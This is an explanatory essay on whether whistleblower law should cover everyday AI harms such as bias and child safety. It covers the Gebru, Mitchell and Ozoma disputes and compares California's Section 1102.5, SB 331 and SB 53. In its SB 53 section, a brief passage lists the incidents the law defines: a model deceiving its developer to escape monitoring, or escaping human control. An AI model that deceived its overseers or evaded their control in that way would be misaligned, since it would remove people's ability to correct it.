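# Whistleblower protection for everyday AI harms: the case made by AI ethics scholars and tech-worker advocates

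## Why did tech workers ask for whistleblower protection over bias and discrimination?

Whistleblower protection laws stop employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing. Some AI ethics scholars, tech-worker advocates and whistleblower lawyers argue that these laws should cover reports of everyday AI harms as fully as warnings of a catastrophe. Everyday AI harms reach people through ordinary use of AI products, and include bias, discrimination, danger to children and consumer harm. A worker who spots one of these harms has a problem, because it may well be legal.

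Tech workers were asking for this protection before California passed SB 53, the 2025 law that protects some reports of catastrophic risk from AI. Their demand took shape in 2020 and 2021 around two Black women who left large tech companies: Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and Ifeoma Ozoma, a public policy manager at Pinterest. Gebru had a dispute with Google over research on a product. Ozoma's dispute with Pinterest was over pay and treatment at work, and California legislated only on that kind of dispute.

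### What a whistleblower law has to settle

A whistleblower protection law has to define who is protected, what they may report, whom they may report it to, and what they can recover if their employer punishes them for reporting. Such punishment, whether a firing, a demotion or a lawsuit, is called retaliation. A report is called a protected disclosure if it meets the law's conditions on what is reported, who receives it, and the worker's grounds for believing it.

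California's general whistleblower statute, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry, so it applied to Google and Pinterest long before anyone drafted a law on AI. Under Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), an employee may report information to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She may also testify before a public body or refuse to take part in something illegal. She needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, so she is still protected if she turns out to be wrong. An employer who retaliates owes her a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, and a court can also award her attorney's fees. A notice from CSUDH, a California state university, also lists reinstatement and lost wages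 as remedies.

California's legislature built up whistleblower protection in stages. Justice Liu (2023) recounts in the California Supreme Court's decision in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* that the original 1984 law protected only reports to the government. Lawmakers added the right to refuse illegal work in 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, and extended protection to internal reports in 2013. The case concerned a bartender who complained to a nightclub's owner about three unpaid shifts. The owner fired her and threatened to report her to immigration authorities. The court held that her complaint was a protected disclosure even though the owner already knew about the unpaid wages, which matters for anyone who raises a problem with the managers responsible for it.

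Through all these changes the legislature kept a violation standard, which protects a report only if the worker reasonably believes that somebody broke a law. The alternative is a danger standard. New York's version protects a report of a substantial and specific danger to the public, whether or not anybody broke a law. Suppose an engineer finds that a chatbot gives teenagers tips on starving themselves, in a state where no statute or rule forbids it. A danger standard would probably protect her if she reported it, but a violation standard would not.

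### Gebru's exit from Google

In 2020 Gebru and several colleagues, some at Google and some outside it, wrote a paper on large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. One such model, BERT, already powered Google's search engine. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarized a draft. The authors had four worries:

- Training takes a great deal of electricity. The benefits tend to go to wealthy organizations, while climate change hits marginalized communities hardest.
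- The training text comes off the internet in quantities too large for anyone to audit. Racist and sexist language gets in, and people with little presence online drop out.
- Effort spent on ever larger models is effort not spent on systems that might achieve understanding, or that need less data and energy.
- Readers easily mistake fluent text for meaning, and errors can do damage. In 2017 Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", which led to his arrest.

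Gebru later told MIT Technology Review that on the Thursday before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, ordered the authors to retract the paper. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page response to the feedback she could gather, and asked for a conversation. Kacholia replied the following Monday, asking her to confirm that the authors had withdrawn the paper or taken their names off it. Gebru said Google had watered down research results before, and that she had expected something similar this time.

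That week she asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on regulation to protect ethical AI researchers, "similar to whistleblower protection". She also asked how anyone could trust research in the field with so much censorship and intimidation. The Dissenter's *Google Employees Demand Whistleblower Protections After Retaliation Against AI Researchers* dates the post two days before her exit on December 2. *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers* (Kahn, 2020) dates it a day later.

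She also emailed an internal mailing list for women and their allies, telling colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because nobody was accountable for acting on them. She described the order to retract as the silencing of marginalized voices. The email appears in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

Google and Gebru agree that she offered to leave on certain terms, but Google says she resigned and Gebru says she was fired. In an email to staff that Platformer also published, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone consulted in the review of the paper, and had said she would otherwise leave and work on an end date. Google treated this as a resignation. Gebru says she wanted to settle a last day after her vacation, but the company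 ended her employment immediately, citing behavior "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". The distinction matters legally because an employer that merely accepted a resignation can deny having punished anyone.

Dean objected that the authors shared the paper one day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that they had ignored newer work on energy efficiency and reducing bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, found this odd, saying that his own submissions had been checked for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

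Section 1102.5 would have covered Gebru's complaints about the treatment of women and Black staff more easily than her paper. Workplace discrimination is illegal, and according to The Dissenter she had complained to human resources as well as to her peers. But a company breaks no obvious law by training a model on text that nobody has audited, using a lot of electricity to do it, or withholding its own employees' research. A particular product might break discrimination law in a particular use, but Gebru and her coauthors were writing about a whole class of lawful technology. The statute's list of recipients also doesn't include a conference audience.

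A danger standard would have covered more subjects, but this paper might not have met it, because a survey of general risks is hard to describe as a report of a specific danger. The researchers seem to have wanted something closer to academic freedom. Fortune (2020) quotes a letter in which Gebru's former team insisted that their research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests". Emily Bender, a coauthor with tenure at the University of Washington, drew on her own position to make the same point about academic freedom.

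Still, some lawyers thought whistleblower law was the right tool. Sonia Katyal, who co-directs the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology, told VentureBeat two weeks after the exit that existing law was "totally insufficient". She feared that companies would hire the most talented researchers and then muzzle them. She also worried about secrecy, because a company can answer almost any disclosure about an algorithm by calling the information confidential and proprietary. Section 1102.5 leaves some room for that answer because it does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets.

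Others VentureBeat interviewed were less enthusiastic. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran an algorithm-auditing startup, supported more protection but called whistleblowing a last resort and wanted companies to build channels for dissent first. J. Khadijah Abdurahman of Columbia University asked which workers such a law would actually protect, and preferred a broad movement that included Uber drivers, warehouse workers and content moderators.

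### Mitchell's firing and the March 2021 letter

Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other co-lead, on February 19, 2021. Five weeks earlier, it had locked her out of its network after she used automated software to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, according to Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*. Google said she had committed multiple violations of its conduct and security policies, including "exfiltration" of business-sensitive documents and other employees' private data, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). When the lockout began, the Alphabet Workers Union, to which Mitchell belonged, had said it was concerned about retaliation. On the day of the firing, Google also told staff that it had finished investigating Gebru's exit, but it did not publish the findings.

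Mitchell's case is less legally clear-cut than Gebru's, and perhaps more typical. A worker needs evidence to show reasonable cause, but collecting it can give the employer a separate ground for dismissal. A retaliation claim would depend on questions such as whether Google would have fired someone else for the same search, which the public record does not settle.

In March 2021 Google Walkout for Real Change, a group of Google employees, published a letter asking Congress and state legislatures for stronger whistleblower laws. VentureBeat reported that they wanted researchers and other tech workers to be able to "call out harmful technology when they see it". Section 1102.5 requires a violation rather than harm, and much of the later argument is about that difference. The employees also urged academic conferences to refuse papers edited by corporate lawyers and sponsorship from companies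 that retaliate against researchers. A week earlier the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had recommended government protection for workers who raise concerns about "irresponsible AI development".

In *Ex-Google researcher*, Brown reports that Gebru returned to the subject at a conference later that year and proposed better whistleblower protection for AI researchers, anti-discrimination law, and stronger labor law so that workers can organize against projects they object to. On anti-discrimination law, Gebru reasoned that people from marginalized groups are the ones likely to notice how a system will hurt people like them, and so to push hard about it. If that is right, discrimination inside a company removes the staff who would have reported discrimination in its products. Gebru argued from experience and offered no data, but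 the argument explains why advocates treated Gebru's case and Ozoma's as one problem.

### Ozoma and the gag clause at Pinterest

At Pinterest, Ozoma worked on policies such as removing vaccine misinformation and ending the promotion of slave plantations as wedding venues. She says that while she was the public face of that work, the company underpaid her according to its own pay chart (Michigan Public, *'It Really Is A Gag Order'*, 2021). She also alleged racist comments and retaliation.

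She told dot.LA that when she left Pinterest in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, signing a nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreement was her only way to keep health insurance and pay. Such terms are called gag clauses because they stop workers from speaking. She broke the agreement that June in a Twitter thread, after Pinterest declared its support for Black Lives Matter. Michigan Public reports that she stayed silent for more than a year, which does not fit these dates. She said a lawsuit would have bankrupted her, but Pinterest did not sue. The company first insisted that it had treated her and a Black colleague with similar complaints fairly. Its chief executive later conceded that parts of the company's culture were "broken".

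California had already limited gag clauses in 2018, in response to the #MeToo movement, but mainly for sexual harassment and sex discrimination. Equal Rights Advocates' release on the bill that became SB 331, *ERA Co-Sponsors "Silenced No More" Act to end silencing of workers* (2021), described two Black women who had settled with a large tech company. They could now talk about the sex discrimination they alleged but not the race discrimination. That is a strange distinction for someone who says she suffered both at once from the same manager. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 331 (Leyva)* (2021), committee staff could find "no obvious rationale" for it.

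### What SB 331 changed

Ozoma helped state senator Connie Leyva develop the Silenced No More Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2021. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 331* (2021), covers three kinds of agreement.

Once a worker has filed a claim in court or with an agency, a settlement agreement cannot stop her from disclosing the facts of any kind of workplace harassment or discrimination, or of retaliation for reporting it. Before 2022, this rule covered only sexual misconduct and sex discrimination. She can still ask for a clause that hides her identity, and the parties can keep the settlement amount secret.

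A 2018 law already barred employers from using employment agreements to demand silence about unlawful workplace acts in exchange for a job, a raise or a bonus. SB 331 specifies that these acts include all forms of harassment and discrimination. It also requires any clause that restricts talk about working conditions to state that the worker may discuss harassment, discrimination "or any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful". Ozoma had complained in KQED's *New California Bill Takes Aim at Non-Disclosure Agreements* that companies wrote even their updated agreements to confuse and intimidate, so the required statement is more than a formality.

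The 2018 rule on employment agreements had largely not covered separation agreements like the one Ozoma signed, because severance is not a condition of keeping a job. SB 331 makes clauses in these agreements unenforceable if they bar disclosure of unlawful acts in the workplace. The employer must also tell the departing worker that she may consult a lawyer, and give her at least five business days to do so.

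As the rules are written, a worker who complains of discrimination to human resources, has the chance to consult a lawyer and settles there can still sign away her right to speak. The rules on employment and separation agreements exempt negotiated settlements of discrimination claims raised through a company's internal complaint process, and the rule on settlements applies only to claims filed in court or with an agency.

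Thirteen business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, arguing that it would "essentially eliminate" severance agreements because employers pay severance partly to protect their reputations. The committee's staff accepted that severance might become less valuable to employers. But they noted that a company could still pay for a release from lawsuits and the protection of its trade secrets, and that suing a former worker over a gag clause tends to be a public relations disaster anyway.

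Ozoma's other project, *The Tech Worker Handbook* (2021), is a free online resource. Its four guides by outside specialists cover finding legal help, dealing with reporters, protecting one's data and physical safety, and whistleblowers' accounts of their own experience. She lists drawing attention to "consumer harms" among the reasons a worker might speak up, and she wrote the handbook for contractors, warehouse staff and cooks as well as engineers. The handbook does not urge workers to blow the whistle. In *How to Build a Slingshot to Take on Big Tech Goliaths*, an interview with Hendrix (2021), Ozoma, who had lost both her job and her health insurance, said a worker should first ask whether she can afford to lose her job and pay for her own insurance.

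She also told Hendrix that most of the prominent tech accountability organizations she approached about SB 331 were not interested in supporting it. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was an exception and appears on the committee's list of supporters. In March 2021, it called tech whistleblowers "an essential mode of AI accountability" in *Join us and Whistleblower Aid on March 25th!* (2021), an advertisement for a session on safe whistleblowing with Ozoma.

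### Could SB 331 cover a discriminatory product?

SB 331 deals with contracts and unlawful acts in the workplace, so biased products are not its obvious target. But the definition of those acts includes harassment, discrimination, and any other conduct that the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. It is unclear how far this extends to biased products.

The committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill uses a restaurant to illustrate what employers can stop workers from disclosing. A restaurant can make its staff promise not to say that the burgers taste bad, because bad burgers are legal, but it cannot make them keep quiet about spoiled meat that violates the health code. The victim of the unlawful act therefore doesn't have to be a worker. By the same logic, an engineer who reasonably believes that her company's hiring software illegally screens out older applicants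 could say so despite a gag clause. If the company's image generator draws every doctor as a white man, that is probably legal, so the clause could stop her from disclosing it.

The bill's drafters chose this limit deliberately. The original text covered "potentially unlawful" acts, but the committee's staff objected that nearly any conduct is potentially unlawful, and Leyva proposed the phrase "reasonable cause to believe", taken from Section 1102.5. SB 331 therefore has the same violation standard that offered Gebru's paper so little protection.

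Even in the hiring-software case, the wording leaves room for argument on both sides. The spoiled meat is in the restaurant's kitchen, but the software does its damage in a customer's hiring process, so a company could argue that this is not "in the workplace". It could also point to the clause that lets employers protect trade secrets and proprietary information. The worker's lawyer would reply that staff built and tested the software at work, and that a company cannot use secrecy to hide an illegal act.

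Suppose the worker wins them and takes her story to a newspaper. Her employer cannot enforce the gag clause against her, but SB 331 does not forbid firing her for the interview, so she would need another law to protect her job. Section 1102.5 does not list journalists among the people she may tell. California's employment discrimination law forbids retaliation against workers who oppose the practices it bans, and it might protect her if the software discriminates against job applicants. Because it is an employment law, it is unlikely to help her if the software discriminates against borrowers or patients.

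## Which reports does California's SB 53 protect, and which does it leave out?

SB 53 gave some AI workers in California a danger standard, which Section 1102.5 lacks. Governor Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Most of it deals with what AI companies must publish about catastrophic risk, but it also added a chapter on whistleblowers to the Labor Code. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), leaves workers with two kinds of protection:

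- Covered employees, roughly those whose jobs involve safety, may report a danger that breaks no law, as long as it results from a catastrophic risk.
- Every employee may report a violation of law, including a violation of SB 53 itself.

For everyday AI harms, this changes almost nothing, because the violation standard still applies to them.

### Which companies and workers does it cover?

The whistleblower chapter applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" and has extra duties if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A startup that licenses another company's model and sells it as hiring software is not a frontier developer, so only Section 1102.5 protects its staff.

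In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That list is out of date. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold for large developers, so xAI is large too. Anthropic told legislators in 2025 that the bill would govern developers like itself, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*. Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with OpenAI's, are almost certainly over the computing threshold by now. Nobody outside the companies can draw up an exact list, because the act does not require them to publish how much computing power went into each model.

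A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The act lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or gets hurt.
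- A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read SB 53 broadly enough to cover anyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to cover only the staff assigned to catastrophic risk. Neither reading would probably cover an ethics researcher with a job like Gebru's at Google, because biased training text is not a critical safety incident. The law also excludes contractors, although the Institute suggests that some who work full time for one company could argue that they are really employees.

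### What counts as a catastrophic risk?

A danger has to pass several tests before a covered employee can report it under this standard:

- **Size:** The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the company's share price does not count.
- **Single incident:** All of that harm must come from one incident.
- **Type:** The model must do one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it escapes the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
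- **Contribution:** The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the company's work on the model must contribute materially to the harm.

The act also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and information people could find elsewhere in much the same form. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the listed types are things that used to require an expert.

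For deaths and serious injuries, the danger standard requires a risk to more than 50 people in a single incident. A safety engineer who reasonably believes that a model could escape control and kill 49 people cannot use it, but she could if she reasonably believed the same incident could also seriously injure two others. A risk of 200 deaths spread over 20 separate incidents of ten each also falls short. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts this with New York's whistleblower law, under which a significant danger to one person can be enough.

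SB 53's protection depends on the type of incident as much as its size. A covered employee may report the risk that a model will attack a hospital network on its own and endanger 1,000 patients. If a criminal directs the model to mount the same attack, the danger falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, however many patients it endangers.

Even a report of a billion-dollar loss may go unprotected. The act protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. A model that could steal $2 billion without hurting anyone would meet the definition of catastrophic risk, but a company could argue that it doesn't endanger public health or safety.

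Everyday AI harms fail these tests no matter how many people they affect. When a chatbot gives teenagers tips on starving themselves, each teenager falls ill after her own conversations, so there is no single incident, and bad health advice is not one of the listed types. Hiring software that screens out older applicants does not kill or injure anyone.

The definitions have also left out events much closer to the act's purpose. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, September 2026) reported that the act had not covered a hack involving OpenAI, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called this a mistake.

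### Does harm have to occur first?

The text of SB 53 protects reports made before harm occurs. A covered employee may report that her company's activities "pose" a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which is by definition a risk of future harm. A December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press concluded instead that the act, unlike comparable laws in other industries, does not protect such reports. Wiener told the Public Press that he thought the protection applied "before or after", and he was right about reports made before harm.

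The list of critical safety incidents determines which employees are covered and which events a company must report to the state, but it does not limit the dangers that a covered employee may report. The confusion probably arises because most incidents on the list require somebody or something to have been harmed.

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which campaigns for transparency and oversight, told the San Francisco Public Press that a worker would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. That overstates the burden, since the worker needs only reasonable cause, not proof. But it is still hard to have reasonable cause to believe that one incident could hurt 51 people rather than 30, particularly when nothing like it has happened before. A careful engineer who can't estimate the number might well stay silent.

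### What can employees outside safety roles report?

SB 53 protects people who report catastrophic risk. It also preserves Section 1102.5, including the right of employees who are not covered to report violations of SB 53. The whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg overlook this second protection when they say, in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), that the act protects only people who report catastrophic risk. Ganz and Koch describe both kinds of protection correctly in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

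The right to report violations covers more than it may seem to, because SB 53 gave developers new legal duties. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. So if someone in marketing learns that her company skipped a test promised in its framework, she may report this to the attorney general without showing that anyone is in danger. The Institute for Law & AI considers this increase in reportable safety issues the act's major success.

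SB 53 does little for workers who report everyday AI harms. The act defines a framework as a company's protocols for catastrophic risk, so breaking a promise about bias or child safety probably would not violate the act, even if the promise appears in the same document as those protocols.

### Where can a worker report, and what protection does she get?

A covered employee may report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The act does not define "federal authority". Sophie Luskin, who researches technology policy at Princeton, notes in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that the term might not include a member of Congress. Luskin adds that the act does not specify whether "attorney general" means California's or the federal one.

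SB 53 does not protect reports made to journalists or the public. Ronickher and Rothberg write that the act bars confidentiality agreements that would stop employees from speaking publicly, but it bars only gag clauses that block protected disclosures, which do not include newspaper interviews.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The company must update the worker on its investigation every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any she accuses. A worker may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if the company works out who she is, which the act does not forbid, and she turns out to lack reasonable cause, she may have no claim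 under the chapter.

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. California applies a similar test to other whistleblower claims. The test would matter in a case like Margaret Mitchell's, where the employer says it had a separate reason for the firing. The worker can also ask the court for a temporary order against the retaliation, and that order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court may award her attorney's fees.

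The chapter does not mention back pay or damages. Ronickher and Rothberg see this as a serious failing, and Luskin expects it to cause more litigation. The Institute assumes that a whistleblower could recover damages anyway, and the act preserves remedies under other California laws. A fired worker can therefore probably claim lost wages, but she may first have to argue that she is entitled to them.

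The fine for retaliation is unlikely to deter a large company. The maximum is still the $10,000 set by Section 1102.5, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. By comparison, a large developer that breaks SB 53's publication and reporting rules can owe up to $1 million per violation.

It is also unclear what a report would achieve. According to the Institute, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of employees at leading AI companies, run by Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not say how many people responded, so the result may reflect a small group.

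### How the bill got narrower

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024, objecting that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 1047 would have let employees report violations of its safety rules to the Labor Commissioner or the attorney general. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a panel of experts, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

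The panel wrote that covering contractors might improve accountability but would cost more, because developers might need additional reporting channels. It also pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. It said policymakers "may consider" protecting a broader range of reports. This is more tentative than the account in the San Francisco Public Press, which writes that the panel recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

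SB 53 was originally broader than both its final text and the panel's cautious wording. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the version senators considered in April. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a later draft.

| Version | Who could report a danger | Casualties | Number of incidents | Cyberattacks |
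|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Any employee | More than 100 | No limit stated | Any |
| July 2025 | Any employee or contractor | More than 100 | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | Any that the model conducts or assists |
| Final act | Employees responsible for safety risks | More than 50 | One incident | Only those without meaningful human oversight |

Under the July wording, 20 connected incidents with ten deaths each might have counted as one course of conduct. A human-directed cyberattack would also have counted if it endangered enough people. But legislators also lowered the casualty threshold, so a single incident that could kill 60 people qualifies only under the later text.

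Last-minute amendments reduced the number of workers SB 53 protects. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the September 2 version, still describes protection for contractors. Amendments dated September 5 removed contractors, so the outside workers AI companies hire to test and audit their models lost protection. The July draft had also barred developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that assess catastrophic risk, but this ban was also dropped.

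Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late changes. Sunny Gandhi, a vice president at Encode, a youth-led AI policy group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the damage insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi defended the result as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets. He argued that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly against companies.

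The earlier drafts protected only reports to government and within the company, not leaks to the press, which weakens Gandhi's argument. The final act also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets before sharing them. A company with thousands of protected workers might still face more investigations, some of them unfounded, but the act could have limited that burden without excluding the outside testers, who are among the people most likely to find a problem.

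Two groups that had supported early drafts were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told the Public Press that her organization found the narrower definition of a whistleblower "concerning". She argued that the broadest definition best protects workers and the people the technology affects. Rosenberg complained that legislators had "winnowed" the protections down to certain workers and certain catastrophic threats.

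The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed even the narrow version. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they objected to a special whistleblower rule for one industry. They preferred existing law because, they argued, it ties protection to illegal acts, so employers and workers know which reports count. They called the terms of the new standard for reporting dangers "inherently subjective".

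### The harms that no draft covered

Luskin criticizes the final act mainly for demanding too much of people who warn of serious dangers. She calls the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion arbitrary and too high, and objects to the exclusion of contractors, consultants and outside auditors. She also objects to the exemption for lawful federal activity, pointing out that lawful nuclear tests in Nevada damaged people's health.

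Ronickher and Rothberg go further in Bloomberg Government, naming algorithmic bias in hiring, harm to children's mental health and education, and rising energy costs from data centers among the risks that the act leaves out. They are right that the text omits these risks, but their article does not describe a worker who lost a job for reporting any of them. The disclosures it describes concern OpenAI's use of copyrighted material and the company's approach to safety.

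Restoring the July draft would address much of the Signals Network's complaint, but it would not help a worker who reports hiring bias that breaks no law, because every version of SB 53 limited its danger standard to mass casualties or enormous property damage. Legislators knew about the other harms. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists bias and privacy violations among the risks that have already had real-world effects, and describes loss of control over AI as less established.

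In September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order asking state agencies for recommendations on stronger AI safety rules. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists the order's subjects as mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, kill switches and expanded incident reporting. Wider whistleblower protection is not among them. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature and governor an annual summary of covered employees' reports, but the summary need not include reports from anyone else.

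## Do everyday harms deserve the same protection as catastrophic risks?

Equal protection could mean that the law protects workers from retaliation for either kind of report, that they can recover as much if retaliation occurs, or that regulators investigate both kinds with the same urgency. Advocates mostly ask for the first. Luskin writes that a concern about the public interest should not have to involve SB 53's "dramatic occurrences" to be worth reporting. She also wants fuller remedies for both kinds of report, such as the back pay and compensatory damages available under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the federal law that followed the Enron scandal. Matching SB 53's remedies would help workers little, because they are close to those of Section 1102.5. Luskin does not ask regulators to treat a biased image generator as urgently as a model that could help someone make a nerve agent, and the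 case for equal protection from retaliation doesn't depend on their doing so.

The case for protecting whistleblowers who report everyday AI harms has four premises: AI already does serious harm in everyday use, insiders see the harm first, existing law leaves them unprotected when they report it, and the size of a single incident is a poor reason to withhold protection.

### Does everyday AI already do serious harm?

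The most direct evidence on hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which examined how algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics, screened real applicants for several employers. In 10.62% of positions, the algorithm had an adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning roughly that they passed at a substantially lower rate than another group. Adverse impact does not prove that anyone meant to discriminate, and an employer can defend a screening test by showing that the job requires it. Still, about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to the affected positions, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them.

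The evidence on large language models that read résumés is more mixed. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés across 14 job roles. They varied the names to suggest different races, ethnicities and Indian castes while keeping the qualifications fixed, and found little or no bias. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an earlier audit by Wilson and Caliskan in which models favored white-associated names in 85% of cases. The difference may come from the models, the names or how the researchers posed the question, so a worker can't assume her company's tool is biased because another one was.

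A human reviewer may not correct a tool's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés alongside a simulated AI with racial preferences. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. According to *BiasLab*, people who worked without AI chose candidates from each group at equal rates.

The evidence on children is less settled. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general, represented by the same lawyers, filed separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble those Meta settled in August over teenagers and social media. But the suits are allegations, and even a successful one would not measure how often chatbots harm minors.

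Some critics of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, thought California was concerned with the wrong harms. Alex Hanna, head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded after leaving Google, said lawmakers had focused too much on existential risk and too little on specific forms of discrimination, KQED reported. Hanna wanted them to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, told ABC News it was "great to see" a focus on preventing harm before products reach the market, but said the bill did not address many current risks, including bias in algorithms that set workers' pay or decide who gets healthcare. Their remarks support the premise that everyday harms are serious, but both were discussing what lawmakers should regulate, and neither was asking for whistleblower protection.

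Two years before SB 53, Ozoma argued in Bloomberg's *Whistleblowers Warn About the Dark Side of AI* (2023) that people cannot always avoid AI harms by giving up a product. Using ChatGPT or social media is a choice, she said, but a Black patient with kidney disease does not choose the algorithm that determines her care, and a homebuyer does not choose her lender's.

### Do insiders see these harms first?

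Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor at Texas A&M University, argues that technology companies know far more about their products than regulators or the public do, and protect that advantage through trade secrecy, nondisclosure agreements and surveillance of their staff. In *Can Whistleblowing Save Tech?* (2023), she concludes that leaks from insiders are essential to oversight. Her main example is Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who gave tens of thousands of pages of internal documents to Congress, the Wall Street Journal and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets.

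This premise is harder to defend for everyday harms, because outsiders can test for some of them. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot for dieting advice, and academics can send it résumés. By contrast, a company may test whether a model can help build a weapon months before the public hears that the model exists. Even with everyday harms, though, outsiders see only part of what happens. A rejected applicant knows about her own rejection but not about the thousands of others that would reveal a pattern. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* describes itself as the first study to observe one vendor's deployed decisions across several employers, and it appeared only in 2026.

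An insider may also know what the company knew. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) describes how Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, spent three months trying to get the company to fix Copilot Designer, a tool that makes images from written prompts. The prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexually objectified image of a woman. Microsoft told Jones to report his findings to OpenAI, which had made the underlying model, and he did. In December 2023 he also posted a letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. According to Jones, a manager then told him that the legal department demanded that he take it down, and he reluctantly did.

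In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. According to ABC17 News' *Microsoft employee*, he complained that Microsoft marketed the tool as safe, including for children, despite known risks. Microsoft said it appreciated his testing and had recommended that he use its internal reporting channels.

Any user could have typed "car accident" and reported the offensive picture that resulted, but Jones could add that he had warned the company for months and that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the same problems. That information is more useful to a regulator than another offensive picture. His account doesn't describe a firing or demotion, though, so it is better evidence of what insiders can contribute than of what they risk.

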